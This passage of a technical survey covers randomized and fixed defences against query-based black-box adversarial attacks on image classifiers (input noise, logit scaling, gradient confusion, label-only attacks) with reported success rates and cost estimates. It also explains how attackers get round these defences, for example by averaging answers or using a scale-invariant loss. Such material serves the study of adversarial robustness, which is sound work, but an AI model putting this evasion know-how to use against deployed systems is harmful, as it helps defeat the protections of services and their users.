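By the same rule, an attacker who takes larger steps needs fewer pairs. If a step ten times as large changes the score by 0.01, two pairs are enough instead of 200. But a larger step gives a less accurate estimate of the slope at the current image. The attacker also doesn't need to get every comparison right, because errors partly cancel out over many steps, as they do for PGD.

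### Noise in the image or inside the network

Byun, Go and Kim (*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, 2021) found that adding faint noise to each image stopped most of eight query attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Qin, Fan and colleagues (*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2021) argue that such results overestimate how well small noise protects, because they leave out attackers who respond with larger steps. When the noise and the attacker's test patterns both had a strength of 0.01, the NES attack, which estimates gradients as described above, almost never failed on CIFAR-10.

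Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of queries that an attack needs. The bound grows in proportion to $(1+\sqrt2\,\nu/\mu)^2$, where $\nu$ is the strength of the defender's noise and $\mu$ is the strength of the attacker's patterns. Compared with no noise, noise as strong as the patterns raises the bound about sixfold, and noise ten times as strong raises it about 230-fold. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that an upper bound does not prove that an attacker has to send that many queries, so a defender needs a lower bound.

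In experiments, averaging helped some attacks much more than others. With noise of 0.02 and 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack failed on 30.1% of CIFAR-10 images when it used single answers and on 12.1% when it averaged ten. The failure rate of NES fell only from 48.4% to 44.3%, because averaging left fewer queries for further steps. With ten times as many queries, it fell to 34.2%.

Noise worked better on a network that had already been adversarially trained. Qin and colleagues let the attacker choose the step size and the number of answers to average. Square Attack then failed on 11.6% of images when the defence was noise alone, 49.9% when it was adversarial training alone, and 73.0% when it was both. The combined defence had 87.4% clean accuracy, about two points below adversarial training alone. These failure rates are not comparable with robust accuracy under a white-box attack,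 which would normally be lower.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the network's internal values instead. They calculate how often this noise causes a random search to keep a bad change or reject a good one. The error rate rises with the noise but levels off, because an attacker who learns nothing from the scores is still right half the time. Their analysis assumes that the noisy network's average output equals the original network's output. Under that assumption, every adversarial example for the original network also fools the noisy one on average, and the defence only makes these examples harder to find.

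### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' defence multiplies all the logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities, by one random positive number $m$, drawn anew for each query. It does not change the image or the network. The labels stay in the same order, so clean accuracy does not change.

Suppose two labels have logits that differ by 1, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. If $m$ is 0.5, the defence returns 62% and 38%. If $m$ is 5, it returns 99.3% and 0.7%. The margin can therefore jump from 0.24 to 0.99 between two submissions of the same image.

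They drew $m$ uniformly from either 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. They tested the defence on three CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network, using 1,000 images from each dataset. Attackers had 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05, which is larger than the usual 0.031. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded against a ResNet-18 with 95.5% clean accuracy. Bandit uses its earlier gradient estimates to make new ones, and SignHunter searches for the sign of the gradient at each pixel.

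| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | NES | Bandit | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.4 points | 88.4% | 54.9% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| Noise in internal values | 0.6 points | 84.9% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 45.1% |
| Noise added to logits | 0.4 points | 87.4% | 51.1% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
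| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 43.1% | 17.9% |

Logit scaling beats the other defences here, but an attacker can choose NES, which succeeds on 73.0% of images even with the wider range. Robust accuracy is therefore at most about 27%. NES probably does best because it already averages over 30 random patterns at each step. On ImageNet, NES succeeded 56.9% of the time against the wider range, and Square Attack succeeded 48.5% of the time.

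Extra queries barely helped ordinary Square Attack. Against the wider range, it succeeded on 44.5% of images with 1,000 queries and 46.2% with 10,000. The more likely explanation is that the search gets stuck, although Dashtbani and colleagues take the result as a sign of genuine robustness. Square Attack keeps the lowest margin it has seen, and a draw of $m$ close to 0.5 can give a mediocre image a very low margin. Better images then seldom beat that score, however many the attacker tries.

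Averaging several answers for each image makes such luck rarer. These are Square Attack's success rates against the same ResNet-18:

| Answers averaged | Input noise, 0.02 | Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 74.2% | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 94.9% | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| 50 | 91.4% | 72.2% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 84.9% | 74.1% | 73.2% |

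The top two rows come from a separate test with 2,000 images and at most 1,000 steps, so the jump between 10 and 25 answers may be partly due to the change of test. More averaging doesn't always help, since 10,000 queries allow only 100 steps if each step uses 100 answers. Still, averaging roughly doubled the success rate against logit scaling. With 100 answers per step and the wider range, a successful attack took about 2,040 queries on average, 18 times as many as against the undefended network.

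An attacker may not need to average. In the study's threat model, the system multiplies every logit in an answer by the same number $m$ and returns the scaled logits. Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 4 and 2. The gap between the top two is one third of the gap between the first and third, whether $m$ is 0.5 or 10. This ratio falls to zero when the top two labels tie, so an attacker can minimise it instead of the margin, using one query per image. AutoAttack already includes a loss of this kind. Dashtbani and colleagues tested their defence only against averaging, so their results probably overstate its strength against an attacker who knows how it works.

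### Misleading scores without chance

A defender can also mislead the attacker with a fixed rule. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on logit scaling, argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that attackers can average out random changes. Their defence adjusts the reported probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers points away from the true one. With 1,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image, Square Attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against this defence and 47.3% against logit scaling with the narrower range.

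Fu and colleagues compared fixed and random versions of a defence that makes the reported margin jump between two lines as the true margin falls, so an attacker's progress may look like a setback. On ImageNet, the fixed version kept 60.9% accuracy under the best of four attack strategies, and the random version kept 61.3%, but they consider the random version easier to get around.

Fixed rules also have weaknesses. An earlier defence, AAA-sine, changes the reported margin so that it follows a wave. Dashtbani and colleagues had the attacker switch between lowering and raising the margin after ten steps without progress, which raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

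### When the attacker sees only the label

Label-only attacks usually start from a badly distorted image that the classifier already gets wrong. HopSkipJump, a leading example, searches the line between this image and the original for the point where the label changes, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It submits slightly altered images around that point to learn which way the decision boundary faces, takes a step that should bring it closer to the original, and repeats. This takes many more queries than an attack that can see the classifier's scores. *PredCoin* (2021), a paper on defending against label-only attacks, describes HopSkipJump as the best of them at a budget of 5,000 queries.

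Random labels can ruin the halving step, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) randomly changed 5% of a digit classifier's answers, which made the typical perturbation that HopSkipJump needed almost four times as large. They built a version that estimates the noise as it runs and repeats queries where they are most useful. It found perturbations as small as before, with about a third more queries than HopSkipJump used.

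Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested dropout, Gaussian input noise, and random cropping and resizing. Their attack found adversarial examples about as close to the original images as those HopSkipJump found on undefended models, and they concluded that the defences offered "almost no extra robustness". At high noise levels, however, a single attack could take a million queries, which is feasible on the attacker's own computer but may not be on someone else's website.

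Logit scaling gives no protection against label-only attacks, because it never changes the label. An attacker can always switch to one, so altering the scores can't protect better than withholding them. With $m$ drawn from 0.5 to 1,000, logit scaling comes close to withholding them. If two labels' logits differ by 1, the defence gives the top one more than 99.99% on about 99% of draws. Honest users also lose information, as the average gap between the network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.5%. A defender whose users don't need scores could just return the label.

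### What extra queries are worth

How much a defence helps by forcing attackers to send more queries depends on the service. Suppose a website allows each account 1,000 queries a day. At 115 queries per success, an attacker with one account could produce eight or nine adversarial examples a day. At 2,040, producing one would take about two days. If the website charged a dollar per thousand queries, the price of each example would rise from about 12 cents to about two dollars. This might put off someone who needs thousands of examples, but it won't stop someone who needs one. An attacker with many accounts can also get around the daily limit.

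If the defender monitors queries, the extra ones an attacker sends to average out the randomness can help reveal the attack. Attack queries resemble one another more than ordinary queries do, and averaging adds more near-copies. But as Qin and colleagues point out, an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, which forces the defender to store and search a long history.

None of this protects against examples made on substitute networks, which may need only one query to the real system. Qin and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests. Attackers can also reuse a successful example. Logit scaling does not change labels, so an example that works once will work every time, and a spammer who uses 2,040 queries on one image can send it to a million people. Disguising the scores also gives no protection if the network's weights leak.
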